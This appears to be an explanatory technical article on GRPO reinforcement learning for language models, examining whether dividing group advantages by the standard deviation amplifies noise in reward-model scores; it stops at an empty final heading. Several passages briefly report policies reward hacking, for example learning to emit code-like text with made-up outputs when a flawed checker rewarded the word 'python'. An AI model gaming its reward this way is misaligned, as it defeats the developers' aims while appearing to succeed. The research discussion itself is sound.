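# Dividing group advantages by their standard deviation when reward model scores are noisy

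## How a group of reward model scores becomes a set of advantages

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for training language models. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and a scoring system gives each response a number. Training then makes the responses that score above their group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Standard GRPO also divides each response's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) call this division the contested step, since subtracting the average is little disputed.

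A reward model is a trained network that gives a response a single number meant to predict human preference. These scores contain error, which causes a problem when the responses in a group are about equally good, because the standard deviation of their scores may then mostly measure that error.

### The policy gradient and its baseline

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a recipe in which developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments about which of two responses is better, fit a reward model to those judgments, and adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

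The adjustment usually uses a policy gradient. Researchers call the language model the policy, written π, because it assigns a probability to every possible response. The training program samples a response y to a prompt x and obtains its reward r. It then shifts the model's parameters, by an amount proportional to r, in the direction that raises log π(y|x), the log-probability of that response. Averaged over many samples, these shifts move the model toward higher expected reward. REINFORCE is the basic algorithm of this kind.

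Multiplying each response's gradient by its raw reward makes the update noisy. If every response to a prompt scores between 5 and 7, training pushes hard to raise the probability of every sample, and a 7 differs from a 5 only in how large the push is. Subtracting a baseline b, a number that does not depend on the response, removes the part the rewards share without changing the expected update. Probabilities always sum to 1, so the average of b × ∇ log π(y|x) over the policy's own responses equals b times the gradient of a constant, which is zero. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage. Its sign determines whether training raises or lowers the probability of a response, and its size determines how strongly.

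Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the usual algorithm for RLHF, gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict, at each token (a word or piece of a word), the reward still to come. The critic takes up a lot of memory. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) counts up to four models in memory at once under PPO: the generator, the critic, the reward model and a frozen reference copy. The critic is also hard to train because it has to be accurate at every token, while the reward model scores only the finished response, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, points out. GRPO drops the critic. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and uses their mean score as the baseline.

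### The formula and the objective

For a group with scores r₁ to r_G, standard GRPO gives response i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − m) / (s + δ)

where m is the group's mean, s is the within-group standard deviation, √[(1/G) Σ (r_j − m)²], and δ is a small positive constant. *DeepSeekMath* prints the formula without δ. Other papers include it, among them *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), which applies GRPO to robot control and adds the constant for numerical stability. Without it, a group of identical scores would call for dividing zero by zero. Every token of a response receives the same A_i.

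The advantages then enter an objective that GRPO largely takes over from PPO, and that training maximises on average over prompts:

J = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t [ min(ρ_it A_i, clip(ρ_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β KL_it ]

|y_i| is the number of tokens in response i. The ratio ρ_it is the probability of token t under the current model, divided by its probability under the model that generated the response. Once a token's probability has moved in the intended direction by more than the fraction ε, the clipped term stops pushing it further. The factor 1/|y_i| averages over tokens, so a token in a long response carries less weight than a token in a short one. The last term, a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty of strength β, discourages the current model from drifting from a frozen reference model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that, with a learned reward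 model, this penalty helps keep responses among those the reward model can score accurately. The paper drops the penalty when a rule-based checker supplies the reward.

PPO-based RLHF normally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before computing advantages. GRPO keeps the penalty out of the reward, so m and s depend only on the raw scores. Clipping rarely affects the result. The ratio ρ equals 1 at the first gradient step after sampling, and the *DeepSeekMath* run took only one step per round of sampling. In PPO training with learned reward models, Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping took effect less than 5% of the time. The update therefore scales each response's gradient almost in proportion to its advantage.

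### Stopping before the division

Omitting the division leaves mean-only centring, A_i = r_i − m. This looks slightly improper as a policy gradient, because m includes r_i and so depends on the response whose advantage it helps to set. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues tested on language models with learned reward models, avoids the problem by subtracting b_i, the mean of the other G − 1 scores.

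The two advantages turn out to differ only by a constant. The scores of the group add up to r_i + (G − 1)b_i, so m = [r_i + (G − 1)b_i] / G, and therefore

r_i − m = ((G − 1)/G) × (r_i − b_i)

For a group of eight, the constant is 7/8. At a fixed group size it is the same for every response and every prompt, so a slightly larger learning rate (the step size of training) compensates for it. Subtracting only the mean is therefore unbiased, like RLOO, up to a rescaling. Lambert derives the same equivalence, and Bay and Yearick conclude that, of the two operations in the GRPO advantage, only the division changes the objective that training maximizes.

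### What a reward model score means

To train a reward model, developers show annotators responses to the same prompt and record which ones they prefer. They then usually fit the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r_a − r_b), with sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The difference between two scores is then the log odds that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. A difference of 0 corresponds to an even chance, a difference of 1 to about 73%, and a difference of 2 to about 88%.

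Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and the scores have no natural zero. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's early instruction-following model InstructGPT, reports adding a bias that gave human-written demonstrations a mean score of 0. A single bias cannot make scores comparable across prompts, however. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so raising every score under one prompt by three points, while leaving other prompts' scores alone, does not change the loss.

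Subtracting the group mean removes any offset shared by all the scores in a group. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) observes that adding one constant to every score in a GRPO group leaves the centred scores, the standard deviation and δ unchanged. *DeepSeekMath* gives a related reason for using a baseline from the same prompt, which is that it suits a reward model trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

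The spread of the scores is not arbitrary in the way the zero is, since doubling every score would change the predicted preference probabilities. A perfectly calibrated reward model would have a meaningful spread, in units of log odds. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the raw outputs of actual reward models can have arbitrary scale as well as arbitrary offset. One cause is that widening the gap between the scores of a correctly ranked training pair still lowers the loss, so the spread depends partly on how long and how hard developers train. Some developers also add a margin term that requires a minimum gap between the preferred and the rejected response. Two reward models that rank every response identically can therefore produce standard deviations that differ by a factor of several.

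Spread also varies from prompt to prompt within one reward model. Some of this variation reflects real differences in quality, since eight attempts at a short factual question may be equally good, while eight attempts at an essay seldom are. Some of it may come from training. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) finds that the Bradley-Terry loss gives weak updates to pairs of responses whose internal representations are close together, even when the network ranks them wrongly, and that pairs of reasoning responses tend to have close representations. Correcting for this raised accuracy on reasoning comparisons by more than 5% on average. The experiment measured ranking accuracy, not the spread of scores within groups, so it bears only indirectly on GRPO. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a narrow spread always means equal quality, since the reward model may have learned too little about how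 such responses differ.

### Verifiable rewards and the origin of GRPO

A verifiable reward comes from a checker, which usually returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. These values mean the same thing on every prompt. If k of the G responses are correct, the standard deviation s is √(k(G − k))/G, so a group of eight can produce only five values: 0, 0.33, 0.43, 0.48 and 0.50. If all eight responses get the same reward, s is 0 and the group contributes no advantage. Otherwise, s is at least 0.33. Reward model scores are real numbers that seldom tie, and their standard deviation can be 0.8 on one prompt and 0.008 on the next.

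GRPO is now best known for its use with 0/1 rewards, but it was first used with a learned reward model. *DeepSeekMath* built that model from its own 7-billion-parameter base model, sampled 64 responses to each mathematics question, and normalised their scores within each group. The reward model's training labels came from a rule that judged whether answers were correct, not from human preferences, so the first GRPO run used fallible, real-valued scores on questions that had definite right answers.

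Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. In a separate comparison on a smaller model, GRPO also beat a method that reinforces all correct responses equally and never penalises wrong ones. *DeepSeekMath* attributes this to GRPO's graded positive and negative weights. The comparison changed both the source of the reward and the treatment of wrong answers, so it does not show how much the division contributed. *DeepSeekMath* also discusses noisy rewards. It says that existing algorithms rely fully on the reward signal, and cites a carefully annotated dataset of reasoning steps in which about 20% of the annotations were wrong.

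DeepSeek's later models relied more on rule-based checks. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rule-based rewards wherever rules could validate an answer, and a learned reward model for the rest, including creative writing. For the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers did not use neural reward models because they had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without doing the task better. However, the last stage of R1's training ran GRPO again with both rule-based rewards and model-based preference rewards for helpfulness and safety, according to Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*.

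### One group of eight

The first column below lists hypothetical reward model scores for eight responses to one prompt. The scores have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The calculation omits the small constant δ, which would not visibly change the figures.

| Score | Leave-one-out (RLOO) | Mean-only centring | Per-group scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1.26 | 1.1 | 1.38 |
| 2.1 | 1.03 | 0.9 | 1.13 |
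| 1.7 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 1.3 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 1.1 | −0.11 | −0.1 | −0.13 |
| 0.9 | −0.34 | −0.3 | −0.38 |
| 0.5 | −0.80 | −0.7 | −0.88 |
| −0.3 | −1.71 | −1.5 | −1.88 |

If the Bradley-Terry formula holds for these scores, a person would prefer the top response to the second about 55% of the time and to the last about 93% of the time. Under all three calculations, the top response's advantage is likewise closer to the second's than to the last's.

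Standard GRPO's division, called per-group scaling here, multiplies every centred score in this group by 1/0.8, or 1.25. This changes how strongly the prompt influences the model's update compared with the other prompts in the batch, but it cannot change which responses have positive or negative advantages, or how the responses rank. For mixed groups of eight with 0/1 rewards, the multiplier always lies between 2 and about 3. For reward model scores, only δ limits the multiplier, so eight scores within a few hundredths of one another can receive advantages as large as those in the table.

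When the responses in a group score nearly alike, scoring error may account for much of the difference between them. Whether training should still divide by the group's standard deviation in that case is an empirical question. The answer depends on how often a small gap in scores reflects a real gap in quality, and on how models turn out when trained with and without the division.

There are four main approaches. Liu and colleagues only subtract the mean, arguing that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts whose rewards vary little. Standard GRPO keeps the division, which puts every prompt on a common scale however widely the reward model spreads its scores. Wang and colleagues report that the training of Mistral's reasoning model, Magistral, centres rewards within each group but divides them by a standard deviation taken across the batch. The fourth approach is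 to adjust the scores before calculating advantages, or to give less weight to groups whose score differences look like error.

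## What the division does to a nearly tied group

Per-group scaling removes all information about how far apart a group's scores are. Suppose three responses score 0, 0.5 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.408, so their advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Three responses that score 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 have the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.0408, so they get the same advantages. If we only subtracted the mean, the advantages would be −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for the first group and −0.05, 0 and +0.05 for the second.

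*ViRA* (2026), a paper on training agents that inspect images, proves that multiplying every score in a group by the same positive number leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged, just as adding a constant does. The squared advantages therefore average exactly 1 in every group whose scores are not all equal. The paper considers an agent that receives a small penalty for each extra zoom into an image. If all 12 attempts at a question are correct and one of them receives an extra penalty, that attempt gets an advantage of −√11, or about −3.32, however small the penalty is. A wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right gets only −1.

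In a group of two responses, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. Each score lies |r₁ − r₂|/2 from the mean, and the standard deviation is also |r₁ − r₂|/2, so the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the gap is 3 or 0.003.

A small error of fixed size in the scores therefore changes the standardised scores more when the group's standard deviation is smaller, as *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) shows. Suppose the reward model scores the middle response 0.05 too high in each of the two groups of three above. The response's advantage moves from 0 to 0.08 in the wide group and from 0 to 0.71 in the narrow group, where it ties with the best response.

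### When the small constant matters

The constant δ in the denominator restores some dependence on gap size, but only in groups whose standard deviation s is about as small as δ. With δ included, the squared advantages average s²/(s + δ)² instead of 1. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that recommend films, books and music, sets δ to 0.0001. At that value, the advantages in the group scoring 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 shrink by about a quarter of one percent. They would shrink by half only if the group's standard deviation were 0.0001.

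Scoring error is usually much larger than the constant δ, so the constant does not protect against it. If errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the scores of eight equally good responses will spread by about 0.1, which is a thousand times δ.

The constant's effect on nearly tied groups also depends on whether it is added before or after taking the square root of the variance. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) adds it before. When s is 0.01, adding 0.0001 before the square root reduces the advantages by about 30%, while adding it after reduces them by 1%.

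### Splitting a score into quality and error

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, the paper that introduced the training method DARLING, write the score of response i as

r_i = f_i + e_i

where f_i is the response's true quality and e_i is scoring error with variance t². If the errors are unrelated to quality, the variance of the scores in a group is about Var(f) + t². The reliability of the group is the share of this variance that comes from quality:

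reliability = Var(f) / (Var(f) + t²)

Only error that differs between responses to the same prompt counts here, because centring removes any error they share.

Centring and dividing splits each advantage into two parts (leaving out δ):

A_i = (f_i − f̄)/s + (e_i − ē)/s

Here f̄ and ē are the group averages of quality and error. The squared advantages average 1, and quality and error contribute to that in proportion to their variances. Quality's share therefore equals the reliability, and error makes up the rest. These shares are averages over many groups, because quality and error will be somewhat correlated by chance in any one small group. The squared advantages average 1 whether a group's reliability is 0.2 or 0.99, but at 0.2, error contributes four-fifths of that.

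Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the division amplifies noise when t² is large relative to Var(f), and they leave it out of DARLING. The division does amplify noise, but it amplifies the quality differences by the same factor, because it multiplies every centred score in the group by 1/s. The ratio of signal to noise within the group and the order of the responses stay the same. *SocialRL* (2026), which trains models for conversation over several turns, makes the same point about the gradient. For one prompt and a large group, standardising the rewards rescales the gradient by a positive number without changing its direction. If every batch contained a single prompt, the division would act like a learning rate that changed from step to step.

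The gradients from all the prompts in a batch are added together, however, and the division changes how much each group counts in that sum. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of how reasoning degrades when reinforcement learning trains agents, derives a lower bound on the noise in a prompt's normalised gradient estimate. The bound is proportional to one over the prompt's reward variance. The squared signal from that prompt rises by the same factor, so the prompt's own update is no less accurate than before. But the noisy update is now larger relative to the updates from other prompts, so it distorts the sum more.

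### Two prompts in one batch

Suppose a batch contains two prompts. Responses to prompt A differ a lot in quality, with Var(f) = 1. Responses to prompt B are nearly tied, with Var(f) = 0.0025, which is a standard deviation of 0.05. The reward model makes errors of the same size on both, with t² = 0.01.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true quality | 1 | 0.0025 |
| Variance of scoring error | 0.01 | 0.01 |
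| Reliability | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 1.005 | 0.112 |
| Mean squared advantage, mean-only centring | 1.01 | 0.0125 |
| Part of it due to error | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mean squared advantage, per-group scaling | 1 | 1 |
| Part of it due to error | 0.01 | 0.80 |

With mean-only centring, prompt B supplies about 1% of the batch's total squared advantage, and error makes up 0.02 of that total of 1.0225, or about 2%. Dividing each group's centred scores by their standard deviation multiplies A's scores by 0.995 and B's by 8.94, so B's grow about ninefold relative to A's. Prompt B then supplies half of the total squared advantage, and error makes up 0.81 of 2, or about 40%.

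The quality differences between responses to prompt B also grow ninefold. A response to B whose true quality is one standard deviation above average gets an expected advantage of about 0.05 under mean-only centring and 0.45 under per-group scaling. For prompt A, the corresponding figure is about 1 under both. A developer who thinks B's small quality differences matter as much as A's large ones may accept the extra error to learn from them.

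Error's share of the total squared advantage also depends on the proportion of nearly tied prompts. If nine prompts in ten resemble B, the share is about 9% under mean-only centring and 72% under per-group scaling. If every prompt resembles B, it is 80% under both, because the division then scales all the groups' advantages by about the same factor. Leaving out the division therefore does not reduce error's share in a batch where all the groups are unreliable.

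Nor can it correct advantages that have the wrong sign. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often random scoring error leaves the sign correct for a response whose true quality lies one standard deviation from the group's mean. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the probability is

Φ( √(Var(f)/t²) / √(1 − 1/G) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For groups of eight, this is practically 100% on prompt A and about 70% on prompt B. The formula applies with or without the division. Either way, training pushes about three in ten such responses to prompt B in the wrong direction, but with the division it pushes about nine times as hard relative to prompt A.

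Some developers who train on graded scores compute advantages without dividing by the standard deviation. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, where they combine scores from rubrics, an overall judgment by a language model and automatic checks.

### Why 0/1 rewards are milder

With 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation of a mixed group of G responses ranges from √(G − 1)/G, when one response differs from all the rest, to 0.5, when the group splits evenly. Li, Jiang and colleagues show that the scaling factors of any two mixed groups can therefore differ by a factor of at most G/(2√(G − 1)). For groups of eight, that is 1.51, compared with the factor of nine between prompts A and B.

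The limit rises with group size, from about 2.1 for 16 responses to about 4 for 64, the group size in the original GRPO experiment. This is because a larger group can be more lopsided, with a single correct answer among dozens of wrong ones.

Reward model scores and averages of several 0/1 judgments have no such floor. Li, Jiang and colleagues consider a reward equal to the fraction of people who recommended a title. If 40 people answered a request, one list in a group may include a title that only one person named, while the other lists include nothing that anyone named. The division gives that list the same advantage as if all 40 had named its title, so one vote counts 40 times as much as it would if training divided every group by the same number. They treat this as a worst case, and per-group scaling often worked well in their experiments.

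A second difference, which may matter more in practice, concerns exact ties. Bay and Yearick call a group silent when all its rewards are equal. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick calculate from measured solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would be silent. If a reward model replaced the checker on those problems and gave equally correct answers nearly equal scores, with a little error, almost none of those groups would tie exactly. Per-group scaling would then give each group that no longer tied the same total squared advantage as any other group, where before it had no influence.

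A 0/1 checker can also make mistakes. If it wrongly accepts one of eight incorrect answers, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. Subtracting the mean without dividing would give 0.875 and −0.125, so the mistake has a large effect either way. The floor on s limits only how much the division adds to that effect.

### The standard deviation of a small group is itself a guess

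The example of prompts A and B treated s as a fixed property of each prompt. In training, the program calculates s from G scores, so it varies a lot between samples when G is small. If the scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution, the largest standard deviation among groups of eight is about 2.1 times the smallest, even after excluding the 10% of groups with the smallest standard deviations and the 10% with the largest. The factor is about 3.3 for groups of four and about 1.3 for groups of 64. Two groups of eight sampled from the same prompt can thus differ twofold in weight by chance, with the larger weight going to the group whose scores happened to fall closer together.

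The average error is small by comparison. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) approximates how far the expected sample standard deviation, calculated by dividing by G − 1, falls below the true one. For a group of eight normally distributed scores, the underestimate is about 4%. Occasional extreme scores make it larger.

The standard deviation s comes from the same scores it divides, so chance variation does not cancel completely over repeated samples. *SocialRL* finds that, apart from its overall scale, the expected GRPO gradient differs from the ordinary policy gradient by a term of order 1/G, so doubling the group size G roughly halves the difference.

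*MC-GRPO* (2026), which studies training with few responses per prompt, points out that all responses in a group share the same mean and standard deviation, so an error in either one affects every advantage in the group. An error in the mean can turn a positive advantage negative, and *MC-GRPO* shows that randomly flipping the signs of advantages makes training worse. An error in the standard deviation only makes the group's advantages all too large or all too small. Dropping the division therefore removes the error in scale but not the errors in sign.

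One badly wrong score disturbs both the mean and the standard deviation. The eight scores in the previous section's table range from −0.3 to 2.3. If the reward model gave the fifth response 9.1 instead of 1.1, the mean would rise from 1.2 to 2.2 and the standard deviation from 0.8 to about 2.7. Under per-group scaling, the advantage of the response that scored 2.3 would fall from 1.38 to 0.04, while the misjudged response would get 2.53. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization* proves that no advantage can exceed √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for eight responses, so an even larger error would barely raise the misjudged response's advantage. Mean-only centring has no such limit and would give that response 6.9. Per-group scaling therefore limits the damage from a very large error in a single score, but it magnifies small errors in a group whose scores are close.

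### Errors that average out and errors that do not

The harm that error does depends both on its share of the squared advantage and on whether the errors on different prompts push the model in the same direction.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random error, for 0/1 rewards, as error that is independent of the prompt and the response once the correct verdict is known. Systematic error depends on what the prompt and response contain, such as a keyword or a format. Taken literally, this definition makes nearly all of a reward model's errors systematic, because the network normally gives the same text the same score. For a reward model, the more useful distinction is whether the error can be predicted from a feature that the policy can learn. An error that depends on an accidental combination of words in one response acts like random error, because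 that combination will not recur on the next prompt.

Random errors partly cancel across prompts. In prompt B, the quality part of a typical advantage is half as large as the error part. If 100 prompts like B all push the model toward the same improvement, their quality parts add up to 100 times the effect of one prompt. Their error parts point in unrelated directions and add up to only about ten times the effect of one prompt, so the total quality part is about five times as large as the total error part.

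Results with 0/1 rewards broadly support this. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a checker that randomly accepts a fraction of bad answers and rejects a fraction of good ones. The expected gap between the normalised advantages of good and bad answers is J/s, where J is 1 minus the sum of these fractions. Noise therefore shrinks the gap, but training still moves in the right direction as long as J is positive. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of checker errors and find that random errors mostly slow learning. In one of those studies, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the flips.

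The cancellation has limits. Gupta and Joshi report that random errors also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a KL penalty constrains the model. Another model in their survey collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4. In another study, flipping 10% of individual rewards reduced performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping whole groups at rates of up to 15% reduced it by less than 2. Scoring error in a nearly tied group is more like flipping individual rewards, because it affects each response separately.

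Systematic errors do not cancel across prompts. Suppose a third prompt, C, has eight equally good responses, and four of them use a style to which the reward model adds 0.1. The style moves each score 0.05 above or below the mean, which adds a variance of 0.0025 to the random error's 0.01. The scores for prompt C then have the same variance as those for prompt B, so the variance cannot show whether style or quality caused the differences. Mean-only centring gives the favoured style an average advantage of 0.05. Per-group scaling raises this to about 0.45, and the same bias recurs on every similar prompt. On prompt A, where real differences in quality dominate, the same bonus adds only about 0.05 even after the division.

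Reward models do have such preferences. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models, including one that led a public leaderboard, and found systematic errors related to length, expressed confidence, agreement with the user and the writing styles of particular language models (*One Bias After Another*, 2026). When a correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. An older reward model favoured long answers, while several newer ones, trained on data chosen to remove that preference, penalised length.

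Some of these preferences may come from the annotators who supply the training data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators' state when they compare responses can shift their judgments in a consistent direction on certain kinds of prompt. A reward model would probably learn this shift as if it were a real preference, and collecting more data under the same conditions would not reliably remove it.

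Egashira and colleagues tested how systematic errors affect training by altering a correct checker in controlled ways while training models on arithmetic problems. Random errors and wrongly rejected formats delayed learning but led to similar final accuracy. When the checker accepted every response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%, according to figures from Gupta and Joshi. When the trigger was "python", the model learned to write code-like text with made-up outputs, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the correct checker. The main experiments used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps the division, but results were similar with Dr. GRPO, the mean-only method of Liu and colleagues. The policy can therefore learn to exploit a large systematic error with or without the division.

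The division matters most when the systematic term is small and little else separates the responses. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines agents that work through long tasks and rarely succeed. In groups where every attempt fails, a tiny additional reward for intermediate steps supplies most of the variance, and the division enlarges it into a full-sized advantage. Removing only the division changed training from catastrophic to benign. The tiny reward was added deliberately, but the division would enlarge a consistent reward model error of the same size just as much.

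## The case for subtracting the mean only

Liu and colleagues argue against dividing by the standard deviation even when the rewards are 0/1 and come from a reliable checker, so scoring error is not the only reason to leave the division out. They assume that training should maximise the average reward over the training prompts. The policy gradient for that goal contains neither the group's standard deviation nor the response's length, so dividing by either means that training maximises something else.

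### Difficulty bias and length bias

Dividing by each group's standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts whose rewards vary little. Liu and colleagues call this difficulty bias. With 0/1 rewards, these are the prompts that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Dividing by a standard deviation is common in reinforcement learning, but programs usually compute it over a whole batch, so every prompt gets the same multiplier.

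Length bias comes from the factor 1/|y_i| in the GRPO objective, which averages each response's loss over its tokens. Correct responses have positive advantages, and short ones get a larger push per token, while wrong responses have negative advantages, and long ones get a smaller penalty per token. The policy therefore comes to favour shorter correct responses and longer wrong ones. Liu and colleagues found the same factor in five open-source implementations of PPO, although the PPO formula does not contain it. They suspect that it came from pretraining code, where every sequence fills a fixed-length context and dividing by that length only rescales the loss.

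Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. It also divides each response's summed token losses by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of by the response's own length.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" compared Dr. GRPO with GRPO by training the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from the MATH dataset, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Training reward changed similarly under both methods, but under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward gains had slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented this, and the model trained with it gave much shorter wrong answers on five mathematics benchmarks. GRPO also lengthened responses more than Dr. GRPO in a run on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

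Dr. GRPO removes both the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The clearest difference was in response length, and the length division is the more obvious cause of that. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that dividing by the standard deviation did any harm, and the case against it rests mainly on the mathematics.

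### What the division maximises

Let p be the probability that the model solves a given prompt. With 0/1 rewards, p is also the expected reward, and the standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1 − p)). In a large group, mean-only centring moves the model in the direction ∇p, the gradient of the success rate. Per-group scaling moves it by

∇p / √(p(1 − p))

The derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so by the chain rule the expression above is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. When advantages are divided by their standard deviation, training maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts instead of the average of p. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives this result by showing that GRPO is equivalent to RLOO with 2 arcsin √p as the reward.

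The factor 1/√(p(1 − p)), called the difficulty weight, determines how much a small improvement in the success rate p counts. It is lowest at p = 0.5, where it equals 2, and rises to about 4.6 at both p = 0.05 and p = 0.95. Prompts that the model almost always solves therefore gain as much weight as those it rarely solves.

Dividing by the standard deviation can change which updates count as improvements. Suppose an update would raise the success rate on one prompt from 50% to 52% and lower it on another from 5% to 4%. The average success rate would rise by half a percentage point. But 2 arcsin √p, where p is the success rate, would rise by 0.040 on the first prompt and fall by 0.048 on the second, so training with the division would favour the opposite update.

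Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive the same objective and doubt that the choice matters much. They show that several popular algorithms maximise some increasing function of p. For instance, training only on correct responses roughly maximises log p, and dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation roughly maximises the log odds of success. All these functions are highest when the model solves every prompt, so a sufficiently flexible model trained to the optimum would reach the same result with any of them. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of them to p, but they expect the best choice to depend on the task. The choice matters when prompts compete, as in the example above, or when training stops well before the optimum.

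The arcsine result describes very large groups. Bay and Yearick give an exact formula for groups of any size, which they call the group-standard-deviation identity. If some responses in a group are correct and others are wrong, the GRPO update for that prompt is

s × (average gradient of the correct responses − average gradient of the wrong ones)

where each response's gradient is that of its log-probability. Without the division, the multiplier is s² instead of s. In a group of eight with four correct responses, s is 0.5 and s² is 0.25. With one correct response, s is 0.33 and s² is 0.11. An evenly split group therefore has the larger multiplier under both methods. The lopsided group's multiplier is 66% of the even group's with the division and 44% without it.

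Small groups also weaken the difficulty bias because hard prompts often produce no correct response at all. At p = 0.05, about two-thirds of groups of eight are entirely wrong and contribute nothing to the update. Averaging the identity over all possible groups of eight shows that the division multiplies the expected update by about 2.8 at p = 0.05 and by about 2.1 at p = 0.5. The division therefore increases the harder prompt's weight relative to the other by a factor of 1.3, compared with 2.3 in very large groups.

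Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, using the solve rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and treating each problem as if it had a single parameter of its own. In the large-group limit, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time contribute 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. The share from problems solved 40% to 60% of the time falls from 22.8% to 17.5%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share from the very hard and very easy problems rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

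Some developers may want this bias, because in the same simulation it helped with the hardest problems. On the quarter of problems that were hardest at the start, the average success rate reached 99% with the division and 88% without it. The simulated problems shared no parameters, however, so progress on the hard ones could not hurt performance on the others. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) also defends the division, arguing that it acts as an adaptive step size.

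### From difficult prompts to tied prompts

With 0/1 rewards, the success rate determines the standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. With reward model scores, a group can have a small standard deviation at any average score. Eight good translations of a short sentence might score between 4.0 and 4.1, eight failed proofs between −3.1 and −3.0, and eight mediocre summaries between 0.5 and 0.6. The division would multiply the centred scores of all three groups by about the same large number.

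Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts whose responses score alike, however hard the prompts are. If each score is true quality plus error, error makes up most of the spread on many of these prompts. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, the division enlarged a tiny extra reward especially strongly because the training program standardised rewards over individual steps instead of whole attempts, so each group contained many more numbers. The largest possible advantage rises from 1.5 for a group of four numbers to about 14 for a group of 200, and the paper measured advantages of 5 to 9.

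With 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation depends only on p, the probability of a reward of 1, so dividing ∇p by it gives the gradient of another function of p. With reward model scores, two versions of the policy can have the same average score on a prompt but very different spreads. Dividing the gradient of the average score by the standard deviation then generally gives a direction that is not the gradient of any function, so a developer who keeps the division may be unable to name a fixed quantity that training maximises.

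Subtracting only the mean still gives an unbiased gradient of a clear objective, the average reward model score, but this is not an unbiased gradient of quality. Prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely get more weight, even if that variation has little to do with quality. A checker's average reward is the success rate, which developers usually want to raise, while the average reward model score is only an estimate of what they want. Liu and colleagues' argument is therefore somewhat weaker for reward models.

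### Length in a nearly tied group

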